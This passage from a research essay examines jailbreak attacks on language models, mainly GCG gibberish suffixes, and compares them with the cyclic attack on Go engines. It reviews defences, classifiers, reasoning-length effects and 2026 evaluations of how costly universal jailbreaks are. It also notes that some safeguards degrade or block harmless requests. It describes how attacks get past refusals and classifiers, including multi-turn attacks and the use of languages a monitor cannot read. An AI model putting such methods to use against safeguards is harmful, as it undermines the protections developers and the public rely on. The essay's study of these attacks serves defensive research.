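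Circuit Breakers also damaged answers to harmless requests. On a benchmark of innocent requests that models tend to refuse, Llama-3 with this defence gave incoherent replies 77 per cent of the time. Measures that count only refusals miss this problem.

*AnchorRep* aims to stop suffixes from transferring between models. It trains a small set of added weights so that a model's representations of harmful prompts differ from those of another, fixed model. Extra training goals keep the representations of harmless prompts where they were and push those of harmful prompts towards refusal. Training takes up to half an hour on one graphics processor and uses 30 harmful prompts, none with a suffix. The researchers tested five defended models with 2,000 GCG attacks built on 20 source models. At most 1.1 per cent succeeded on any defended model, while 36 per cent had succeeded on Mistral before the defence.

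The defended models sometimes gave fluent replies with no usable information instead of refusing. For example, a model might describe an invented device with an impressive name. The researchers therefore checked apparent jailbreaks by hand.

When five attack methods were run directly against each of the five defended models, the defence lowered the success rate in 21 of the 25 combinations and raised it in none. But attacks that fed numbers straight into the network, in place of words, still succeeded 40 to 88 per cent of the time on the two largest models. An attack that rewords the request in readable language succeeded 42 per cent of the time on Llama-3, down from 50 per cent without the defence.

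The researchers argue that suffixes transfer because models represent prompts similarly, and that *AnchorRep* works by disrupting this similarity. Their results complicate this explanation. When they left out the part of the training that pushes the two models' representations apart, transferred attacks on Mistral still failed, but refusals of harmless requests rose by 32 percentage points instead of 4. The separation therefore seems to have limited these extra refusals more than it blocked attacks. Similar representations also predicted more transfer only within a model family, and the correlation between families was negative.

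In *TrapSuffix*, another defence from 2026, Du and colleagues interfere with the attacker's search. They choose "trap" tokens and fine-tune the model so that a suffix containing them scores slightly better in the search than a random one, though not well enough to cause a jailbreak. Suppose a random suffix has a loss of 3.0, a suffix with a trap token has a loss of 2.5, and a successful attack needs a loss below 0.5. The search moves towards the trap and gets stuck there. If it still finds a working suffix, the trap tokens in it should reveal where it came from.

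Du and colleagues report an average attack success rate below 0.01 per cent and say that the defence also worked when the attacker knew the traps. They could trace suffixes to the defended model 87.9 per cent of the time. The method protects only against suffixes that an attacker finds by searching against the defended model's responses, so it offers no obvious protection against a person who writes a persuasive paragraph.

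Both 2026 defences leave pretraining unchanged and add only a small set of weights, so a model's vulnerability to GCG can change greatly without a change in the breadth of its training data.

### Classifiers around the model

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and add a separate classifier that reads the user's request, the model's reply or both, and blocks anything it identifies as dangerous. Some classifiers read the model's internal activations instead. OpenAI added classifiers of this kind to GPT-5.6 to detect misuse for cyberattacks.

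A classifier is another neural network with its own weaknesses. Nasr and colleagues tested four and got past three of them more than 90 per cent of the time. An attacker has to deceive both the classifier and the model with the same text, but the attacks often did this. However, classifiers are easy to add and can stop unsophisticated attacks.

A model's broad capabilities can even make attacks harder for a classifier to detect. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes how an attacker might talk to a model in a language that the model can process but a weaker monitoring system cannot. This opening wouldn't exist if both systems had the same range.

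Classifiers also block some legitimate work. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it said the model's classifiers would still block some harmless uses as a precaution, but that they made fewer mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch.

### Longer reasoning before an answer

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether letting the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini work through more steps before answering made them harder to attack. They had not trained the models against the attacks.

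In one test, models solved arithmetic problems and were told to ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make them give a particular wrong answer, such as the correct answer plus one. At any given attack strength, the success rate approached zero as the models reasoned for longer. The same was true in most settings when a model looked up an answer on a web page that contained hostile instructions. Longer reasoning also helped against white-box attacks that insert optimised numbers in place of words, although some of these still succeeded.

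This is some of the best evidence for the view that general ability provides robustness. The correct answers were clear, so the attacks tested competence, and the models resisted them better without further training on attacks. But the improvement came from extra computation while answering. Zaremba and colleagues say that scaling up pretraining without adversarial training has improved robustness little, if at all.

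Longer reasoning gave mixed results against harmful requests. Forty human testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts to get a prohibited answer from o1-preview at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference between the three levels in the middle. An automated attacker that could reword its requests succeeded within a few attempts however long the models reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, because answering the reworded request may not break any rule once the attacker has removed the signs of bad intent.

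*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on 12 open models. When the reasoning limit was increased from 100 to 16,000 tokens, one model ignored about 75 per cent of injected instructions, up from about 35 per cent. The higher limit made little difference to refusals of harmful requests.

Wu and colleagues also object that these tests assume the attacker can't see the reasoning. If each token of reasoning had a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing something harmful, the chance that at least one of *L* tokens did so would be 1 − 0.9999ᴸ, which is 1 per cent for 100 tokens and 80 per cent for 16,000. When the researchers checked the reasoning itself for signs that an injected instruction had influenced it, one model's robustness fell from about 90 per cent to below 20 per cent as the reasoning grew longer. This matters most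 when the attacker wants a secret, which leaks as soon as it appears in visible reasoning. It matters less when the attacker wants an agent to send an email, because the attack must then change what the agent does.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps most when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. In its experiments, reasoning added more robustness to models that were already robust, and model size did not explain this. The proposal partly supports the breadth hypothesis, since a broader corpus should contain more of the parts that attacks are made from. However, the paper recommends increasing the resemblance by training on attacked data, which is a deliberate defence.

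### How the models of 2026 stand

Evaluators of current models usually measure how much effort it takes to find a universal jailbreak. Many of these jailbreaks are readable prompts or methods, reusable with different requests, rather than gibberish suffixes. By the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack on one system, but an expert needed more than seven hours to develop a new attack on another system released six months later.

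The institute attributes such gains mainly to the effort developers put into defences. It compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to human attackers, and the scores explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute's team, says more capable models tended to be only slightly more robust, although people had expected them to understand the situation well enough to refuse. The large gains came from targeted investment. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for the biological requests its developer had worked hardest to block, and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The model's pretraining was the same in both cases, so the breadth of its data can't easily explain the difference.

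In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak and found a similarly wide gap between developers. It tested four leading models with several hundred thousand prompts about chemical, biological, cyber and similar threats. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one area. Finding one that worked across every area cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using its tools would need to spend more than $14,000.

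All four models can discuss a wide range of subjects, so all four presumably had broad pretraining. Breadth is therefore unlikely to explain a difference of more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI credits more than a year of investment in layered defences, though it did not test each layer separately. FAR.AI also held back some attacks, and found that expertise could increase the number of successful jailbreaks tenfold on some models.

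These figures describe products, which combine a model with classifiers and monitoring. The model alone may be much less robust. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59 per cent of requests on OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, even though FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the product. The two organisations used different prompts, but the contrast suggests that much of the protection came from outside the model. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent on OpenAI's tests. OpenAI attributes Astra's greater robustness to new safety training and to repeated testing and repair.

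Anthropic has released the same underlying model with different safeguards, under the names Mythos and Fable. Anthropic says that classifiers in Fable 5 detect cybersecurity requests and pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on these tasks. Testing Fable 5 with such requests therefore shows little about what the newer model would do on its own.

After jailbreaks were found in Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, their developers improved the detection of attacks, which they could do without pretraining the models again. In June 2026, during Fable 5's first weeks, SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported a claimed jailbreak that Anthropic rejected. Amazon researchers then found another, and the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that led to a temporary worldwide shutdown. CybersecAsia reports that Anthropic restored the model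 with an updated classifier, which it said blocked that jailbreak more than 99 per cent of the time. The same article reports that the UK institute had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within hours, and that GPT-5.6 came with additional detection systems.

Both companies' models still have weaknesses. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests using four families of automated jailbreak. An attack counted as successful only if at least two of three judge models agreed. Both models resisted most attacks, but the remaining weaknesses were larger than the overall averages suggested. Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but less serious ones may exist.

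Attack success rates also depend on how a model is tested. Cisco found that attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7 per cent of the time with a single message and 24.7 per cent over a longer conversation. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rate rose from 18.1 to 73.4 per cent. Turning on reasoning lowered Grok 4.1 Fast's rate in long conversations by 45 percentage points. Attackers are also automating their work. A technique from the UK AI Security Institute generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and AI agents discover new attack methods, as in the 2026 project Claudini.

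There is much less public evidence about gibberish suffixes on these models. FAR.AI does not report whether its attacks included any. Suffixes built on a small open model rarely worked in the earlier prompt injection tests on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but a search using those models' own weights might do far better.

Readable jailbreaks pose a different problem for the breadth hypothesis. They consist of ordinary sentences, which are abundant in pretraining data, so a defender of the hypothesis can't dismiss them as text that no human corpus contains, as they could with gibberish. Some of these jailbreaks succeed only because they make a harmful request ambiguous, and a model that answers may have made no clear mistake. The UK institute's universal jailbreaks are harder to excuse this way. They reliably extract answers that the developer's policy forbids, and those answers are nearly as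 accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

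## How closely do suffix attacks resemble the cyclic attack on Go engines?

In the argument from suffixes, a string of gibberish is the language model's equivalent of the ring of stones in the cyclic attack on Go engines. The two attacks are similar in many ways, but some of their differences affect what suffixes can show about broad pretraining.

| | Cyclic attack on Go engines | Suffixes against language models |
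|---|---|---|
| Access used in the search | The network's outputs, but not its weights | Usually the weights, though output probabilities were enough for Jev |
| What fails | Judging whether stones are safe, a basic part of the game | Usually refusal, sometimes classification |
| Can a person understand and repeat it? | Yes, well enough to beat new opponents | Anyone can copy a suffix, but few people could explain or compose one |
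| Transfer | A few per cent of games for the program, far more for people | From almost none to almost complete, and usually best between related models |
| More search or reasoning | Helps, but the attack still won 72% of games at ten million visits | Helps against some text attacks when the right answer is clear, much less with harmful requests |
| After a defence | The old attack fails, but a retrained one usually works | Known suffixes often fail, but adaptive attacks beat most of the defences tested |

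Access matters least because it determines who can carry out an attack, not whether the weakness exists. Liu and colleagues did not need Jev's weights.

The kind of failure matters more to the comparison. Tseng and colleagues call a Go engine "human robust" if nobody can make it lose through a blunder that a person would avoid. Both attacks expose failures by this standard, since an amateur would save the ring of stones, and someone who had decided to refuse a request would not change their mind after reading twenty meaningless words. But developers add the refusal policy after pretraining, so suffixes that cause wrong answers, as with Jev, are still the closest match to the cyclic attack.

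The transfer results are hard to compare because a suffix is a fixed string, while a Go attacker responds to the opponent's moves. According to Wang and colleagues, people have used the cyclic attack to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. A person can keep the same strategy and change the moves. The programs trained to attack KataGo were less flexible. One that beat an early version did poorly against later versions, and one that beat the latest version did poorly against the early one.

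The two attacks are most alike in what happens after a defence, but they differ in whether the attacker or the defender uses more compute. During KataGo's nine rounds of adversarial training, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them, whereas in the experiments on Pythia the defender used far more compute than the attacker.

### Could any training data cover these inputs?

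Large rings are rare, but they are legal and easy to describe, so developers can add them to the training data. Wu prepared many by hand, but nobody could do the same for every string of gibberish.

Llama-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁹⁰ suffixes of 20 tokens. A corpus of 10¹³ tokens contains at most 10¹³ different strings of that length, one starting at each token, so it covers at most one in 10⁷⁷ of the possible suffixes. A corpus a million times larger would still cover at most one in 10⁷¹.

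The corpus is also far too small to cover the inputs that language models handle well. If a writer of ordinary English has ten plausible choices for each token, there are 10²⁰ ordinary passages of 20 tokens, ten million times as many as the corpus can hold. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so an engine can train on only a tiny share of them, yet KataGo plays most new positions superbly. Both kinds of system succeed by learning rules that apply to inputs they have never met. A defender of the breadth hypothesis therefore cannot dismiss the success of suffixes as irrelevant to the value of varied data just because no corpus could cover them all.

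Training can cover a kind of input without including every example, however, and one rule covers all 10⁹⁰ suffixes: text that doesn't change the meaning of a request shouldn't change whether the model refuses it. People follow this rule without having seen any of the strings. Models can learn part of it from examples, since adversarial training on some suffixes protected the larger Pythia models against others. The data that helped consisted of deliberate attacks rather than a wider range of ordinary text. Even training on attacks doesn't guarantee that a network learns the general rule, as KataGo's losses to new rings show.

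Accepting this excuse also means giving up the strong version of the hypothesis. If broad pretraining protects a model only from inputs that resemble its training data, an attacker can choose inputs that don't, and easy exploits will remain. The limited version could still be true, and broader data may still make the general rule easier to learn.

Readable jailbreaks further weaken the excuse that the inputs are unfamiliar, because they contain no strange strings of tokens. Pretraining data may rarely combine a harmful request with a cunning cover story, but almost any long prompt is a new combination of familiar parts, and better rules were supposed to let models handle such combinations.

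### What gibberish does inside a model

Suffixes may be less foreign to a model than the word "gibberish" suggests. Zou and colleagues found meaningful fragments in some of theirs. One was an instruction, in broken English, to restate the first sentence with "Sure" in front. This is close to the search's objective, although the search had started from an arbitrary string. Other fragments made much less sense. The researchers contrast the meaningful fragments with attacks on images, which typically contain nothing meaningful. They had the impression, which they describe as anecdotal, that readable structure was more likely when a search covered several requests and several models.

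Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, studied gibberish prompts more systematically. They used GCG to build 20-token prompts that contained no readable request but made Llama-2 and Vicuna output a chosen sentence. The 800 target sentences came from Wikipedia, news headlines, company emails and AdvBench's harmful strings. On Llama-2-7B, the method succeeded for 40 per cent of the Wikipedia sentences and 55 per cent of the harmful ones.

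These prompts were as improbable as random tokens but slightly more orderly. On a measure of how uncertain each token is given the one before it, they scored 13.08, compared with 13.35 for random strings and 12.06 for natural prompts. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki" or a similar token, although none of the target sentences did. Some prompts for headlines contained "news" or "title". The search seems to have found associations the models had learned from web pages.

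Removing or replacing a single token also stopped more than 70 per cent of the successful prompts from working, whereas the cyclic attack works with rings of many sizes and in different parts of the board. These prompts had to make the model reproduce a sentence exactly, so a suffix that only has to prevent a refusal may survive more changes.

Cherepanova and Zou found that harmful sentences were no harder to elicit than harmless ones, and suggest that safety training doesn't extend to prompts so unlike ordinary text. But the harmful sentences were also among the most predictable, and more predictable sets of sentences were generally easier to elicit.

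Broad pretraining may even help a model understand noisy text. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, searched for noisy strings that two chat models could translate back into a given sentence. Each search started with the sentence's own words, shuffled and mixed with special characters. Five other models then answered questions about invented facts written in this form. They averaged 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 98 per cent for the original sentences and 54 per cent for the shuffled starting strings. Two pretrained models without chat training also solved simple mathematics problems in this form, about half as often as in plain English.

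The models appear to pick out the relevant words and infer their order. The strings kept many of the original words, and the method worked much less well when Duan and colleagues excluded those words. This is more like reading a badly damaged sentence than understanding a secret language. Still, a model could well learn to do this from the typing errors and corrupted files in its training corpus, which are part of the variety that was supposed to protect it.

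A suffix can change the style of a model's answers. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Unseen*, searched for a suffix that made Llama-2 answer harmless questions point by point. When they added it to harmful requests, the model gave harmful answers 67.8 per cent of the time, although the search had used only harmless examples. A suffix that made the model write in verse produced no harmful answers. Some suffixes that the researchers built from harmful examples gave the answers to harmless questions a recognisable style, such as heavy repetition, but others had no effect on style that they could identify.

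### Patterns that are predictive but fragile

The best-known theory of why such attacks exist comes from research on images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that classifiers use any pattern that predicts the right label, including ones that people can't see and that attackers can easily reverse.

Let *y* be +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and let a feature *f* assign a number to each input *x*. The feature is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero, which means it tends to point to the right class. It is robust if this average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the most damaging small change to each input. A useful feature that fails this second test is called non-robust.

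Suppose ear shape scores +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, while a faint texture scores +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs. An attacker can shift each score by 0.2. This lowers a cat's ear score only to 0.8, but it lowers the texture score to −0.1, the value for a dog. If a classifier adds the ear score to 20 times the texture score, an ordinary cat gets 1 + 2 = 3 and an attacked cat gets 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, so the classifier labels it a dog. Ordinary training does not discourage such a heavy weight on texture, because both features separate cats from dogs perfectly in unaltered photographs.

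To test the theory, Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs slightly so that a classifier mistook each one for a different class, chosen by a fixed rule. They then relabelled each photograph with the mistaken class, so that every label looked wrong to a person. A new classifier trained on these images labelled 43.7 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly, choosing from ten classes. Because the labels in its training set didn't match the visible content, the new classifier must have learned from the alterations. Architectures that learned more from such images were also more vulnerable to attacks built on the original classifier. This fits the theory's explanation that attacks transfer because different models learn the same fragile features.

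In another experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features that a robust classifier used. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust model. Better data can therefore make a model robust, but making this data required a model that had already been adversarially trained.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some attacks exploit bugs, or accidents in how one network turned out. Nakkiran looked for changes that fooled one classifier while ten others still gave the right answer. These attacks succeeded 98.6 per cent of the time on their target but only 0.8 per cent of the time on a newly trained classifier. Ordinary attacks fooled the new classifier 52.1 per cent of the time. A classifier trained on the altered images learned nothing useful about ordinary photographs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created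 Equal* (2026) keeps this distinction, describing bugs as blind spots of a particular set of weights.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they agreed bugs exist and had not meant to deny it. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, raised a different problem. In a version of the relabelling experiment with randomly chosen classes, faint traces of robust features could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy. The version with a fixed rule avoids this because its robust features point to the wrong class.

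A newer explanation is superposition. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, but the features then interfere with one another. Suppose a network represents three features, A, B and C, as arrows of equal length in a plane, 120 degrees apart. B and C add up to the exact opposite of A, so an attacker who adds both to an input containing A cancels A completely, though neither is related to A. The three rarely occur together in ordinary inputs, so the arrangement normally does little harm.

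*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) shows in synthetic settings that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable. It also finds that models trained on similar data develop similar interference, which would explain why attacks transfer between them. Based on experiments with toy models and an image classifier, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples.

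These theories differ on whether broader pretraining would help. More data should help if an attack exploits a bug caused by too little data, but more data of the same kind will only reinforce a pattern that really does predict the answer. Varied data would discourage patterns that hold in one source and fail in another, but not those that hold everywhere. Breadth could also make superposition worse, since a broader corpus may give a network more features to fit into the same number of dimensions. Neither superposition study tests this on language models.

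### What the theory predicts for Go and for text

Wu suspects that KataGo uses a running count. This would be a fragile feature, because it is right for almost every group in ordinary play but wrong when an attacker closes a loop. Ilyas and colleagues' theory predicts that engines trained on similar games will share the mistake, and several do misjudge loops.

But the theory leaves much of the Go case unexplained. Nakkiran points out that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on the data. The correct count and the running count are such a pair if the data contain no rings, so the data can't determine which one a network learns. Something else must favour the running count, perhaps its simplicity. The theory also doesn't explain why KataGo failed to learn the correct rule when nearly a fifth of its training games were against an opponent that built rings.

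For text, the theory predicts that suffixes will exploit real regularities in the pretraining data and transfer between models that learned from similar text. The "wiki" tokens and RoBERTa's triggers fit the first prediction. The second has less support, since suffixes failed to transfer even between two sizes of Llama-2 trained on the same corpus, although many of them barely worked on the model they were built for. This failure and the fragility that Cherepanova and Zou found suggest that many suffixes depend at least partly on bugs in a single model.

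The search method probably affects how much a suffix depends on bugs. Nakkiran found bugs by excluding whatever worked on other classifiers. A suffix search over several models instead favours whatever works on all of them, and Zou and colleagues thought they saw more readable structure in suffixes found this way.

### One cause or two?

The best argument for a common cause is that self-play and next-token prediction both reward average performance, so a rule that fails only on rare inputs can survive until an automated search finds those inputs. This would explain why, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited these weaknesses in KataGo before their research, even though it had been in public use since 2019. It would also explain why training against known attacks leaves systems open to variants, and why suffixes can cause wrong answers that have nothing to do with refusal. On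 this account, the problem is not peculiar to narrowly trained systems like Go engines, and broader training would not be expected to remove it. The account's weakness is that it applies to almost any trained system and doesn't predict how much effort it will take to find exploits.

The argument that the two attacks are different phenomena is that they leave different abilities intact. KataGo misjudges the board, and in some positions even a billion visits of search do not correct the mistake. A chat model under attack usually still answers the question it was asked, so it still represents the request. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* compared one adversarial suffix with random suffixes of the same length on a small Qwen model. The adversarial suffix reduced activity along the refusal direction to roughly the level of harmless instructions. Chat models also seem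 easier to repair, since 256 training examples removed much of Llama-2's weakness to GCG, while nine rounds of adversarial training left KataGo vulnerable to new cyclic attacks. On this view, the Go engine lacks a general concept of a group's liberties, whereas the chat model represents the request adequately but that representation is only weakly linked to refusal.

The evidence suggests that suffixes that only prevent refusals are a different phenomenon from the cyclic attack. A common cause is more plausible when a suffix makes a model misclassify a document, because the model then gets a question wrong that it can otherwise answer. The 2023 experiments provide little evidence about this second kind of suffix, because Zou and colleagues searched for suffixes that produced harmful output and did not test whether a suffix could make a model answer a question incorrectly.
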